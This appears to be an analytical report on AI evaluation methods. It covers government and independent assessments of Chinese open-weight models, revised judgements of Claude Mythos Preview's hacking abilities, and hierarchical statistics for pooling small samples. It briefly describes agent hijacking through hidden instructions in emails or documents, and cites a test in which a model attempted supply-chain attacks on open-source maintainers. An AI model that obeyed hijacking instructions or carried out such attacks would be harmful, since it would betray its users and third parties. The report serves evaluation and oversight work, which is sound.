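In July, CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2 was "probably" the most capable open-weight model overall at the time of its release. It needed the "probably" because the claim included models it had not tested. In May, it had claimed only that V4 was the most capable Chinese model *evaluated by CAISI*. The July claim's limit to the time of release also mattered because Moonshot had announced K3 the day before publication.

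V4 had been one of the strongest open-weight models before GLM-5.2, and the two scored within about two percentage points of each other on all seven non-cyber benchmarks, with V4 slightly ahead on two. The only large gap was on CTF-Archive-Diamond, where GLM-5.2 scored 39% and V4's imputed score was 32%. V4 had no ExploitBench score. CAISI wrote that GLM-5.2 "probably" had the highest cyber abilities of any open-weight model, but its comparison with V4 depended on V4's partly predicted CTF-Archive-Diamond score.

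CAISI attached no probability to the word "probably", so a reader cannot tell whether it meant 60% or 95%. It also used the word inconsistently. In the body of its report, CAISI described GLM-5.2 as "probably" more robust than other open-weight models against agent hijacking, in which hidden instructions in an email or document take over an agent. In the summary, it wrote only that the model "appears potentially" more robust.

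The assessment also compared Z.ai's claims about GLM-5.2 with CAISI's own results. Z.ai had written that GLM-5.2 was the strongest open model on standard coding benchmarks, and that its ability lay roughly between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI agreed with the claim about open models, adding "probably". It disputed the comparison with Opus because GLM-5.2 scored 42% on PortBench, significantly worse than even Opus 4.6, which had scored 60% in May. CAISI built PortBench and keeps it private so that developers cannot train on it. CAISI also noted where Z.ai had published no results, such as on cyber ability and safeguards.

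CAISI tested a compressed version of GLM-5.2 because Z.ai seemed to serve that version to its customers. To check its set-up and whether the compressed model had lost much ability, CAISI reproduced Z.ai's published scores on two benchmarks, GPQA-Diamond and AIME 2026. On the maths benchmarks, CAISI used Z.ai's recommended prompt, which asks the model to lay out its answer in a fixed format. Scores were 5–10% lower without that prompt.

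### The dispute over eight months

Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, a newsletter about open models, traced CAISI's large gap to V4's low scores on CTF-Archive-Diamond, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2. CAISI's table supports this. With CAISI's weights, V4 averages 63.1% and Opus 4.6 averages 70.7%, and these three benchmarks account for the whole difference. On the other six, with the remaining fields weighted equally, V4 averages 84.1% and Opus 4.6 averages 84.7%. These simple averages are cruder than an IRT fit, but they suggest that V4 would have looked level with a model less than three months older if CAISI had left out the three benchmarks. The ±28-point interval does not cover this uncertainty, because the calculation takes the choice of benchmarks as given.

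A few benchmarks matter so much for good reason. In the simple IRT model, the information a task provides about a model's ability is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), so a task that the model solves half the time provides more than six times as much as one it solves 96% of the time. All the leading models score above 90% on the maths tests, so those tests are of little use for comparing them. V4's result on FrontierScience, where it did slightly better than Opus 4.6, is harder to explain this way because no model scored above 79%.

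CAISI partly answered the charge of choosing convenient tests by stating in its report that it had committed to its benchmarks in advance and had not selected them based on results. This rules out picking tests because V4 did badly on them, but it does not show that the tests, or the equal weights for five fields, fairly represented what people use models for. CAISI also changed the set afterwards. The 15 benchmarks used for the overall scores in July do not include ARC-AGI-2, which accounted for more than 40% of the gap between V4 and Opus 4.6. CAISI may have had good reasons for the change, but the May and July results are not on quite the same scale.

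The private tests are harder to check, since outsiders cannot inspect PortBench for errors or for tasks that happen to suit American models. But if CAISI published it, developers could train on it, and it would lose much of its value. CAISI noted that V4 did better on the benchmarks DeepSeek had chosen than on CAISI's own. This could mean that DeepSeek had tuned the model to well-known tests, or that V4 is worse at hacking, abstract puzzles and rewriting programs. Testing V4 on new questions similar to the public ones would help distinguish between these explanations.

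Brand and Lambert also objected to the plain software CAISI used to run the models as agents. Developers train their models for richer tools, such as Claude Code, and Stanford AIMS Lab notes that results on agent benchmarks depend on this surrounding software as much as on the model. CAISI's formula has no term for the software, so the "ability" it estimates is that of a model in one set-up. But better tools would help the US models too, and nobody has shown that they would narrow the gap. Brand and Lambert disagree about its size. Brand thinks the best open models are close to the closed ones, while Lambert thinks the closed ones are further ahead.

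Other estimates of the gap are mostly smaller. DeepSeek's technical paper put V4 about three to six months behind the frontier, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. CAISI's report inferred a gap of about two months from DeepSeek's benchmark scores, which makes the disagreement look larger than it is. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. It also found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. AISI tested only cyber ability and found V4 comparable to a model five months older on short tasks. On a simulated network attack, V4 did worse than a model seven months older that had not been at the frontier.

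A second disagreement was about whether the gap was growing. CAISI's chart showed the American and Chinese trend lines diverging, although its written findings did not mention a widening gap. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* compared this chart with an index from the company Artificial Analysis, in which the gap had stayed roughly constant, and suggested that CAISI probably had a political agenda. The article's only evidence for this was the difference between the charts. AISI found that the gap in cyber capabilities was narrowing, from 6–10 months through most of 2025 to 4–7 months. In July, CAISI added shaded bands to its chart to show the range of straight trend lines consistent with the data.

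In May, CAISI promised a more detailed account of its method. The July report added an explanation of the trend lines but did not give the task-level results that outsiders would need to repeat the fit. As of early December 2026, CAISI does not appear to have published the full account. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a NIST report, covers related methods for estimating task difficulty and uncertainty but does not document the eight-month result.

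None of these estimates puts V4 level with the best US models, so its ranking below them seems reliable, but the eight-month figure is much less so. A better summary of the evidence would have been "three to eight months, depending on the skills tested."

### What one score hides

A hypothetical model with GPT-5.5's score on CTF-Archive-Diamond and V4's scores on everything else would have a weighted average of 70.9%, almost the same as Opus 4.6's 70.7%. Its overall score would make it look like an ordinary model from February, even though it could hack about as well as one of the strongest models from April. An official worried about cyberattacks would learn very little from that score.

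GLM-5.2 is a real but milder example. Its overall ability matched that of a model from December, but its cyber ability matched that of a model from February, so anyone who judged its hacking ability by its overall score would have underestimated it.

A single score is useful because abilities usually rise together. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs, and 0.68 between pairs from different fields. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* also describes a smaller pattern that remains after removing this common factor. It calls the pattern "Claudiness" after Anthropic's Claude models, which tend to be strong at programming and weaker at vision and maths.

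These correlations describe broadly trained models, but the unusual models are the ones that matter for a risk assessment. The correlations are of little use for judging a model deliberately trained for one purpose, and Epoch AI's *FAQ* warns that specialised models may receive low scores despite being very capable in their own field. Developers can also try to make a model weaker in one field, as Moonshot did when it removed cyber-related data from the training of K3.1 Pro.

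Evaluators can look for such models by comparing each benchmark score with the score the formula predicts. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-Bench Verified, as did Google's Gemini models on a geography test that uses images. A score far from the prediction on a dangerous skill would be a reason to test further. Evaluators can also estimate several abilities per model, as *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* does, but this takes more data, which is scarce in the first week. CAISI's separate cyber scale is a workable compromise, although a model can be good at some kinds of hacking and poor at others.

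### Why "months behind" is not a measure of risk

A lag in months depends on both the gap in ability and the speed of the frontier, and it can be calculated in more than one way. Epoch AI's average lag of four months for open models corresponded to a gap of eight points on its index. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024, and at that rate eight points take about seven months. GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 were also about eight points apart, and OpenAI released them eight and a half months apart. The same eight-point gap can correspond to a lag of four, seven or eight and a half months because the frontier moves in jumps and companies release models at irregular intervals.

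A model can also drop in the rankings without becoming less dangerous. Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on Artificial Analysis's index in July 2026 and ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). Anyone who had downloaded K3 could still do as much with it as before.

The lag also does not reflect safeguards or price. AISI estimated that a cyber range run cost about $85 with Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with V4, so an attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4 for the price of one with Opus 4.6.

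AISI treats the lag as time for defenders to use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. The danger at the end of that period depends on what frontier models could do at its start. An open model eight months behind in May 2026 was comparable to GPT-5, while one with the same lag in December 2026 would be comparable to the leading models of April, when Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had observed.

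## How early judgements of Claude Mythos Preview were revised

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and described it as a leap in finding software flaws and turning them into working attacks. It limited access to roughly 50 companies under Project Glasswing so that they could repair important software before similar models became common. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reported that some critics dismissed the restriction as a PR move. AISI published its own test results about a week after the announcement.

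### What AISI concluded in April

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported a 73% success rate on expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could complete before April 2025. Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish The Last Ones, the simulated company network on which AISI later tested Kimi K3. It finished in three of ten attempts and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It did not complete Cooling Tower, a second range that simulates an industrial control system.

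AISI inferred from these results that the model was "at least capable" of attacking small, weakly defended company networks on its own once given access. It would not say whether the model could attack well-defended systems, because its test ranges were undefended. It also declined to treat the failure on Cooling Tower as evidence that the model was weak at attacking industrial equipment, since the model had got stuck in the range's ordinary IT systems. It expected the model to score higher with more computing power, because performance was still rising at the limit of 100 million tokens per attempt.

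The words "at least" made the conclusion a lower bound, so no later success could contradict it, but officials could not tell from it how much worse things could be. AISI and CAISI used almost the same sentence about Kimi K3 in July, although K3 had finished the range only once in ten attempts and completed five fewer steps on average. Anyone comparing the two conclusions without the scores would have thought the models equally dangerous.

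### Three in ten, then six in ten

In May, AISI tested a newer checkpoint, a version of the model saved later in its training. It completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten.

The success rate on The Last Ones doubled from three in ten attempts to six in ten, but ten attempts per checkpoint are too few to show that the newer one was better at it. If the two checkpoints were equally able, any nine of the 20 attempts were equally likely to be the successful ones. Of the 167,960 ways to choose those nine, 31,060 (18.5%) give the early checkpoint three successes or fewer. The newer checkpoint is equally likely to get three or fewer, so by Fisher's exact test, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 37% of the time.

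On Cooling Tower, the second range, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) puts every other model, including the early checkpoint, at zero successes in ten attempts. The newer checkpoint succeeded three times. This difference is not conclusive on its own either, since all three successes would fall to the same checkpoint by chance about 21% of the time. But the newer checkpoint did better on both ranges, with nine successes in 20 attempts overall against three for the early one. If we keep the number of successes on each range fixed and assign them to the two checkpoints at random, a gap that large appears only about 7% of the time.

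That is still short of the conventional 5% threshold, but the test doesn't include other relevant evidence. None of the other models AISI had tried could finish Cooling Tower, so it is unlikely that any good model would occasionally solve it by luck. Epoch AI also reports that the newer checkpoint did much better on other cyber tests. Together, the evidence makes a real improvement likely, though its size on these ranges remains very uncertain.

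More attempts could have shown whether the two checkpoints' success rates differed. If the true rates were 30% and 60%, between 40 and 50 attempts with each checkpoint would give a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference at the 5% level. The Decoder reported that Mythos Preview could cost five times as much as an Opus model. At that price, 90 attempts would cost around $38,000, judging by AISI's costs for Opus 4.6.

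### The partners already had the newer version

In May, AISI retested Mythos using the checkpoint that Anthropic had given its partners on 7 April. AISI's first results came from an earlier and weaker version, as Alexander Barry, a statistician who does some work with METR, pointed out. The retest therefore did not show that the model had improved since its launch, although Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, wrote that Mythos "appears to have gained new capabilities".

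When AISI published its April results, they were already out of date as a description of the model Glasswing companies were using. AISI had tested the model before deployment, which is normally an advantage, but developers keep training models during that period. Its April post called the model "Claude Mythos Preview", whereas METR, which also tested the early version, labelled its result "Claude Mythos Preview (early)".

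The missing label affected a public argument. Sceptics said that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released the same month, matched Mythos Preview on many cyber tests and had caused no catastrophe. According to Epoch AI, the sceptics were right about the early version, which was very close to GPT-5.5. On The Last Ones, for example, each model succeeded in three of ten attempts. The partners' version was considerably stronger at writing exploits, but several of the tests then available were too easy to show the difference.

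### From eight months to 4.7

AISI also had to revise its estimate of how fast the whole frontier was moving. It tracks time horizons on short cyber tasks, using 80% reliability and a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for instance, had a horizon of 16 minutes. To estimate the pace, AISI fits an exponential curve to the best models of each period:

*h*(*t*) = *h*₀ × 2^(*t*/*d*)

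Here *h*₀ is the starting horizon, *t* is the number of months since the start, and *d* is the doubling time in months. In November 2025 AISI estimated *d* at eight months. In February 2026 it estimated 4.7 months, counting from the arrival of reasoning models in late 2024. In a year, a 16-minute horizon grows to 45 minutes if the doubling time is eight months, and to 94 minutes if it is 4.7 months.

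By April a rougher version of the faster figure was in public use. A commentator quoted in Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows "unprecedented" attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* told business leaders that AI capabilities in cyber offence were doubling every four months. If this was 4.7 months rounded down, the rounding turned a sixfold annual increase into an eightfold one. The commentator also left out the qualification that AISI had measured a narrow set of self-contained tasks.

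Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. AISI could not say by how much, because its tasks were no longer hard enough. It had checked that the 4.7-month estimate did not depend heavily on any single model by leaving out one at a time, which gave estimates between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

That check could not reveal the effect of the token limit, which turned out to be larger. AISI's *More compute, more capability* found that, for models released over the previous year, the trend was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens per task than with 2.5 million. Newer models make better use of extra tokens, and a low limit cuts off the longest tasks first. When AISI raised the limit, one recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about four hours. The estimate for the frontier as a whole rose from about two hours to 14. The longest task in the suite in May was 12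 hours, so the higher figure probably relies on extrapolation.

The Decoder reported that the doubling time fell from 67–91 days to 40–50 days with the new token limit. Even the range under the old limit of 2.5 million tokens is only two to three months, so part of the acceleration since February comes from looking at a more recent set of models rather than from the change in budget.

### A new trend or a jump

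In May, AISI wrote that it was unclear whether the two models were an isolated break or part of a faster trend. An isolated break would raise the trend line without changing its slope, while a faster trend would make the line steeper. AISI could hardly have drawn a firmer conclusion from the data it had, because two models released in the same month can show that the frontier was above the old line in April but provide almost no evidence about the slope afterwards.

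GPT-5.5 came from a different company, which ruled out the explanation that only one model family had made the recent gains. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports AISI's view that the gains were not limited to a single family. But Epoch AI, which combined about 15 cyber benchmarks into one index, estimated that the partners' version of Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval of three to 13 months), while GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (one to five months).

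Later models offer a better test of whether April was an isolated jump. If it was, the frontier should have kept rising at about its old pace. On CyScenarioBench, Irregular's set of multi-stage attacks, Mythos Preview succeeded 29.2% of the time, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI's later GPT-5.6 Sol scored 27%, which would fit a jump followed by a pause. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra then reached 59%. That model also had a perfect score on ExploitBench, according to Gooding in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. Four months earlier, Mythos Preview had stood apart from every other model on that benchmark.

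On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that both OpenAI models had broken into Zero Energy, its hardest range, in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. Zero Energy has stronger security than The Last Ones, and its designers did not build in a route to the goal. AISI now wrote of an "acceleration" and said there was no evidence it would slow down, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test*, whereas AISI had left the question open in May.

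The later evidence favours a faster trend, although one that moves in steps. It does not give a new doubling time, because none of these tests measures a time horizon. It also does not fully resolve the question about well-defended systems that AISI declined to answer in April. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines, but nobody was watching the network, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended.

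### Harder tests for the same model

When Anthropic launched Mythos Preview, no public exploit benchmark was hard enough to measure it. The company relied on examples as evidence, such as previously unknown flaws the model had found and exploited. On 22 May, *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) added quantitative results from two new academic benchmarks and an updated Anthropic benchmark.

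The first was ExploitBench, which uses flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. Counting attempts with automatic prompts raised Mythos Preview's full exploits from 18 to 21, while every other model tested under the same conditions stayed at zero. Anthropic ran the Claude models itself, but the benchmark's designers checked the results and the records of the attempts.

ExploitGym is broader, with 898 known flaws in the Linux kernel, Chrome's engine and other programs. A model gets two hours per flaw, with some security protections switched off. Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 and Opus 4.6, released two months earlier, on 15. The designers told Epoch AI that only 60–70% of the flaws allow a full exploit, so 157 is about 25–29% of those that do. The count also leaves out 69 cases in which Mythos Preview broke in through a different flaw from the intended one, which would still be a success for an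 attacker.

The third test used 12 real thefts from smart contracts, programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency. In simulation, Mythos Preview exploited all 12 and took $35 million, about $15 million more than the next model. This is the weakest of the three results because, with so few contracts, one or two large ones can determine the total.

METR tested the same model on general software tasks. An agent attempts each task six times, for about 1,000 runs in all, which should take a day. Restarts, repairs and checks for cheating extend this to at least one or two weeks, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. On 8 May METR put the 50% time horizon of the early version of Mythos Preview above 16 hours, and warned that its measurements beyond that point are unreliable. Only five of its 228 tasks are that long, The Decoder reported.

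On the day of the announcement, *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* (Donahue, 2026) predicted a horizon of about 16 hours by comparing pooled benchmark scores with METR's earlier results. This method gives a first estimate quickly, and METR's result of "above 16 hours" is compatible with the prediction. But that result would be equally compatible with a prediction of 30 hours, and METR tested the weaker checkpoint, so the prediction has not been properly tested.

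The same ceiling affects a comparison that makes Mythos Preview look ordinary. AISI calculated from METR's results that software time horizons doubled every 4.2 months with the model excluded and every four months with it included. METR's tasks only go up to 16 hours, so its results could not have shown a big jump even if there had been one.

The evaluators agreed that Mythos Preview was stronger than earlier models, and both AISI and METR found that it had reached the limit of their tests. However, the evaluations were not fully independent. Epoch AI's index includes AISI's scores and several of Anthropic's, so its seven-month figure is not separate confirmation of either organisation's results.

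### What the vulnerability records show

Software companies and researchers register flaws in a public list, where each gets a number and usually a severity rating. If Mythos Preview was as good at finding flaws as Anthropic said, the list should have grown.

On 16 April, CSO (2026) reported that the security firm VulnCheck could attribute only one recorded flaw to Project Glasswing. Of 75 records that mentioned Anthropic, 40 credited its researchers, according to daily.dev. The low count was weak evidence against Anthropic's claim, because only nine days had passed since the announcement, companies often fix a flaw before they disclose it, and a record need not name the tool that found it.

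Epoch AI's *Disclosure of serious cyber vulnerabilities spiked around the release of Claude Mythos* (2026) counted all high- and critical-severity flaws published by 21 large organisations, which avoided the problem of attribution. On 2 July it put the June total at about 1,500, more than 3.5 times the monthly high before Mythos Preview. Epoch AI later raised the June figure to about 1,550 but lowered the multiple to just over three, because late changes to the vulnerability records had raised the earlier high from roughly 440 to 490. July's total was about 2,500, five times the revised high.

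The rise is too large for revisions of that size to explain, but it could come from more searching rather than a better model. Project Glasswing increased the amount of searching by offering up to $100 million in free use of the model, and OpenAI launched a similar programme. The number of flaws found is roughly the effort spent looking multiplied by the number found per unit of effort, so five times as many flaws could come from a model five times as productive, or from five times as much searching with a model no better than its predecessors.

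Evidence is mixed on whether Mythos Preview finds software flaws better than other tools and models. In curl, a widely used data-transfer program that people and AI tools had already examined heavily, it found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no sign that it did better than earlier tools. The startup AISLE claimed that even small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, although recognising a flaw in code that somebody has already picked out is easier than finding it. By contrast, The Decoder reported that the security firm XBOW found Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer flaws than Opus 4.6 on a fixed set of tests. But XBOW also thought that giving GPT-5.5 more time was often better value.

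Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was clearly a large advance in exploiting flaws, but that its advantage in finding them was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws were serious. This seems right, and fewer false alarms may matter a good deal in practice because a person has to check each report. The records still provide little evidence about harm, since attackers can no longer use a flaw against updated systems once a company has found and repaired it.

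### Five reasons to revise

A new figure for the same model may correct the old one, or both may be accurate measurements of different things. The history of Mythos Preview includes four of the five common reasons for a revision, all but the simplest.

| Reason | In this case | What it usually means |
|---|---|---|
| More runs | AISI published no further attempts with the early checkpoint | Corrects an error due to chance |
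| Larger computing budget | AISI's trend was 60% steeper with 50 million tokens per task | Corrects an underestimate |
| New checkpoint | From three to six in ten, and from zero to three in ten | Records a change in the model |
| Better test | ExploitBench and ExploitGym showed a lead that easier tests had hidden | Corrects a blind spot |
| Evidence from use | Recorded flaws rose to five times the old record | Can do either |

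Running the same test on the same model more times is the clearest case of a revision that reflects only better measurement, because it just narrows the uncertainty interval. Raising the token budget also leaves the model unchanged. AISI found that no model completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens, so a test capped at 10 million would have recorded no completions, even though some models could succeed with more. But if tokens become cheaper, a budget that only a government could afford in April may be within a criminal's reach by the autumn, and raising the limit then reflects a real change in the danger.

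When a new checkpoint is tested, the old results normally remain valid for the old version. AISI had tested two different sets of weights, so it could treat the May figures as an addition to the April ones. But the May figures did correct the view of any reader who had used the April figures to judge what Anthropic's partners had. Whether a revision corrects an error therefore depends partly on what people thought the first figure described.

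The doubling times are harder to classify. Progress at the frontier sped up as new models arrived, but the estimates also depended on the token limit and on which models AISI included. Evidence from use is even harder to classify, because the model, the number of people using it and the software they examine all change at once. It is the only one of the five that comes from outside a test, and it usually arrives last. To tell whether a better model or a larger search produced the findings, somebody would have to run old and new models on the same code with the same budget and count what each finds.

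## HiBayES and the pooling of small samples from several evaluators

A week after a model's release, several evaluators may each have tested it a few times and found different success rates. Analysing each result separately wastes information, because the evaluators all tested the same model, but adding up all the attempts wrongly treats the tests as identical. Hierarchical statistics instead estimates each evaluator's success rate partly from its own results and partly from the others'. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) sets out AISI's version of this method for AI evaluations, along with software that anyone can use.

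### Weighing one result against the others

Imagine that three evaluators give a new model the same hacking task. A nonprofit sees two successes in 10 attempts, a government institute 12 in 40, and the developer 27 in 50. Partial pooling moves each success rate towards a pooled mean:

estimate = *w* × own result + (1 − *w*) × pooled mean, where *w* = *t*²/(*t*² + *s*²)

Here *s* is the sampling error of the evaluator's own result, which is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) for a success rate *p* in *n* attempts. The spread *t* is the standard deviation of the success rates that evaluators would find with unlimited attempts. Those rates can differ because tools and settings differ. An evaluator with many attempts has a small *s*, so its estimate stays close to its own result. If evaluators hardly differ, *t* is small and all their estimates move close to the pooled mean.

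The pooled mean weights each result by 1/(*t*² + *s*²). With *t* = 0.10 it is about 0.37, and the estimates are:

| Evaluator | Own result | *s* | *w* | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit (2/10) | 0.20 | 0.126 | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| Institute (12/40) | 0.30 | 0.072 | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| Developer (27/50) | 0.54 | 0.070 | 0.67 | 0.48 |

The nonprofit gains the most, with its standard error falling from 0.126 to about 0.091, as if it had made 19 attempts instead of ten. The 95% interval for the pooled mean runs from 0.22 to 0.52. Treating all 100 attempts as a single sample would give 0.41 with an interval from 0.31 to 0.51, which is too narrow because it ignores the differences between evaluators. The pooled interval would narrow more if a fourth evaluator made 40 attempts than if the existing three doubled theirs.

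### Three evaluators barely reveal the spread

The calculation took *t* = 0.10 as given, but nobody knows *t*, and the answer depends on it:

| *t* | Pooled mean | Nonprofit | Institute | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| 0.05 | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.44 |
| 0.10 | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.48 |
| 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.52 |
| Very large | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.54 |

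Software can estimate *t* from the results, but three results are too few for a precise estimate. A standard method gives 0.15, with a 95% interval from about 0.03 to beyond 0.5, the largest spread that success rates can have. We therefore cannot determine from the data which of the middle rows is right. The analyst has to rely on an outside assumption, such as one based on how much the same evaluators disagreed about earlier models. An honest rapid assessment would include several rows of this table.

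The simple formula also fails when an evaluator's attempts all fail or all succeed. If all ten of the nonprofit's attempts had failed, its estimated sampling error would be zero, its weight would be 1, and its estimate would stay at exactly 0% whatever the other evaluators found. HiBayES avoids this by working with the counts of successes and with log-odds, as item response theory does.

### What HiBayES estimates

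Evaluation results are nested. A run is one attempt at a task, tasks belong to a domain such as coding, and each model attempts tasks in several domains. Luettgau and colleagues also allow for subdomains, such as two coding benchmarks within the coding domain. A simplified version of their statistical model, where "~" means "drawn from", is:

successes ~ Binomial(*n*, *p*)

ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = domain effect

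domain effect ~ Normal(model effect, *σ*)

The spread *σ* has the same role as *t* above. HiBayES estimates all these quantities at once and gives an interval for each. The method is Bayesian, so it starts from a prior, which describes the values the analyst considers plausible before seeing the data. If the prior and the statistical model are right, a 95% interval contains the true value with 95% probability.

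In the first demonstration, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. HiBayES estimated its accuracy at 47% on coding (44–49%) and 84% on reasoning (83–85%). A plain average over all the questions would be about 78%, mostly because there were more reasoning questions. HiBayES put the overall level halfway between the two domains. The second demonstration compared the same model with GPT-4o on four benchmarks and found GPT-4o better on two of them, as ordinary t-tests had.

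Neither example shows much of an advantage in precision. Luettgau and colleagues present the conventional standard errors as too narrow, but they compare those errors with their own 95% intervals, which should be about twice as wide on each side. A conventional 95% interval for the coding score would run from 44% to 50%, almost the same as theirs.

The third demonstration is closer to the problem of assessing a model in its first week. Four models attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for agents, about ten times at each setting. On most tasks, a model either passed every time or failed every time. A statistical model that gave each task its own success rate fitted this pattern much better than one that did not. Longer reasoning improved o3-mini's results at every level of difficulty, but improved o1's only on easy and medium tasks. Even this experiment had 11,650 attempts in total, so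 it provides little evidence about how the method performs with 50.

With so few attempts, the prior matters a great deal. Under the prior in the first two demonstrations, domains are expected to differ by about 0.1 in log-odds or less, which is 2.5 percentage points near 50%. Coding and reasoning differed by 37 points, and data from thousands of questions easily outweighed the prior. With ten attempts per domain and a spread of 0.1, each domain's own result would have a weight of about 2%, and the two estimates would be nearly equal. Luettgau and colleagues argue that stating a prior at least lets others criticise it, and they recommend checking what it implies before the analysis, a step that is essential for a small sample.

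Their rule for declaring two models equivalent, which requires only that the narrower interval lie entirely inside the wider one, is also risky. A model with two successes in ten attempts has a very wide interval, which would contain the interval of an older model with 30 successes in 100. Under the rule, the two would count as equal, although the new model's true rate could be 50%. In a relative assessment, where a finding of "no more capable" can justify a release, this would reward testing too little.

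Later work better supports using hierarchical models on small samples. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compared four methods on progressively less data. The hierarchical estimates of how much reasoning helped were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than those from the cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole groups of results. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) still chooses non-Bayesian tools for its software, although it concedes that one of its recommendations is evidence for Bayesian methods.

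### When pooling misleads

None of the HiBayES demonstrations combines results from different evaluators. An analyst could add evaluators as another level of the model, but partial pooling would then treat their differences as random variation around a common value, when the differences often have a specific cause. Suppose the developer got 54% because it had better tools and a larger token budget. Then 54% would be the best available estimate of what a skilled attacker could achieve, and lowering it to 48% through pooling would introduce an error.

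Token limits alone can have a large effect on scores. Pilditch (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the same writing tasks with limits of 50, 500 and 5,000 tokens. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score rose by 0.34 from 50 to 500 tokens, and by 0.61 from 50 to 5,000. This is an extreme case, because 50 tokens are too few for most writing tasks, but no analyst should average those three scores. Including the token limit as a variable in the analysis would solve the problem if there were enough data, but with three evaluators, nobody could separate its effect from everything else that differs between them.

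Double counting makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The obvious case is a result that enters twice under different names. For example, pooling AISI's scores for Claude Mythos Preview with Epoch AI's cyber index would count those scores twice, because the index already includes them.

Repeated attempts at the same task are a subtler case. If an evaluator makes *m* attempts at each task and the results of any two attempts at a task have correlation *ρ*, then *n* attempts are worth about

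*n*/(1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones as evidence about tasks of that kind. Suppose the developer's 50 attempts were ten at each of five tasks. If the model nearly always passed or nearly always failed each task, as in GAIA, *ρ* might be 0.8, and the 50 attempts would be worth about six. Two evaluators that share the same five tasks have the same problem, because the second adds almost no information about other tasks.

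Different questions can also be near-copies of each other. Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, used software to group questions by meaning and gave each group a common success rate. In their tests of attacks on two small models, the usual methods overstated the number of independent samples by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. At a factor of 5.6, intervals should be about 2.4 times as wide. On one set of attacks, the correction changed the two models' scores from 0.31 and 0.21 to 0.26 and 0.24, removing most of the apparent difference between them. Yet the corrected intervals were narrower than the usual ones, probably because they describe the average over the groups already in the benchmark and leave out how much a new group might differ.

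Selective reporting is harder to fix, because the published data don't show that results are missing. A developer that wants its model to look safe could run five sets of ten attempts and publish only the set with the lowest success rate. If the true success rate is 30%, the published figure will average 14%. Partial pooling would not correct for this selection, so the low figure would also lower the other evaluators' estimates. The only real protection is for developers to commit to a set of tests beforehand and publish every result.

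### Updating as results arrive

A rapid assessment should change with each new batch of attempts. For a single success rate, the arithmetic is simple if the prior is a beta distribution, Beta(*a*, *b*), in which *a* and *b* work like earlier successes and failures. After *k* successes in *n* attempts, the updated distribution is

Beta(*a* + *k*, *b* + *n* − *k*)

and its mean is (*a* + *k*)/(*a* + *b* + *n*). Beta(1, 1) treats all success rates as equally likely at the start.

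With a uniform Beta(1, 1) prior, two successes in ten attempts give a Beta(3, 9) distribution, with a mean of 25% and a 95% interval from 6% to 52%. If eight of the next 30 attempts succeed, the distribution becomes Beta(11, 31). The mean rises only to 26%, but the interval narrows to 14–40%. Updating after each attempt gives the same distribution as updating once at the end.

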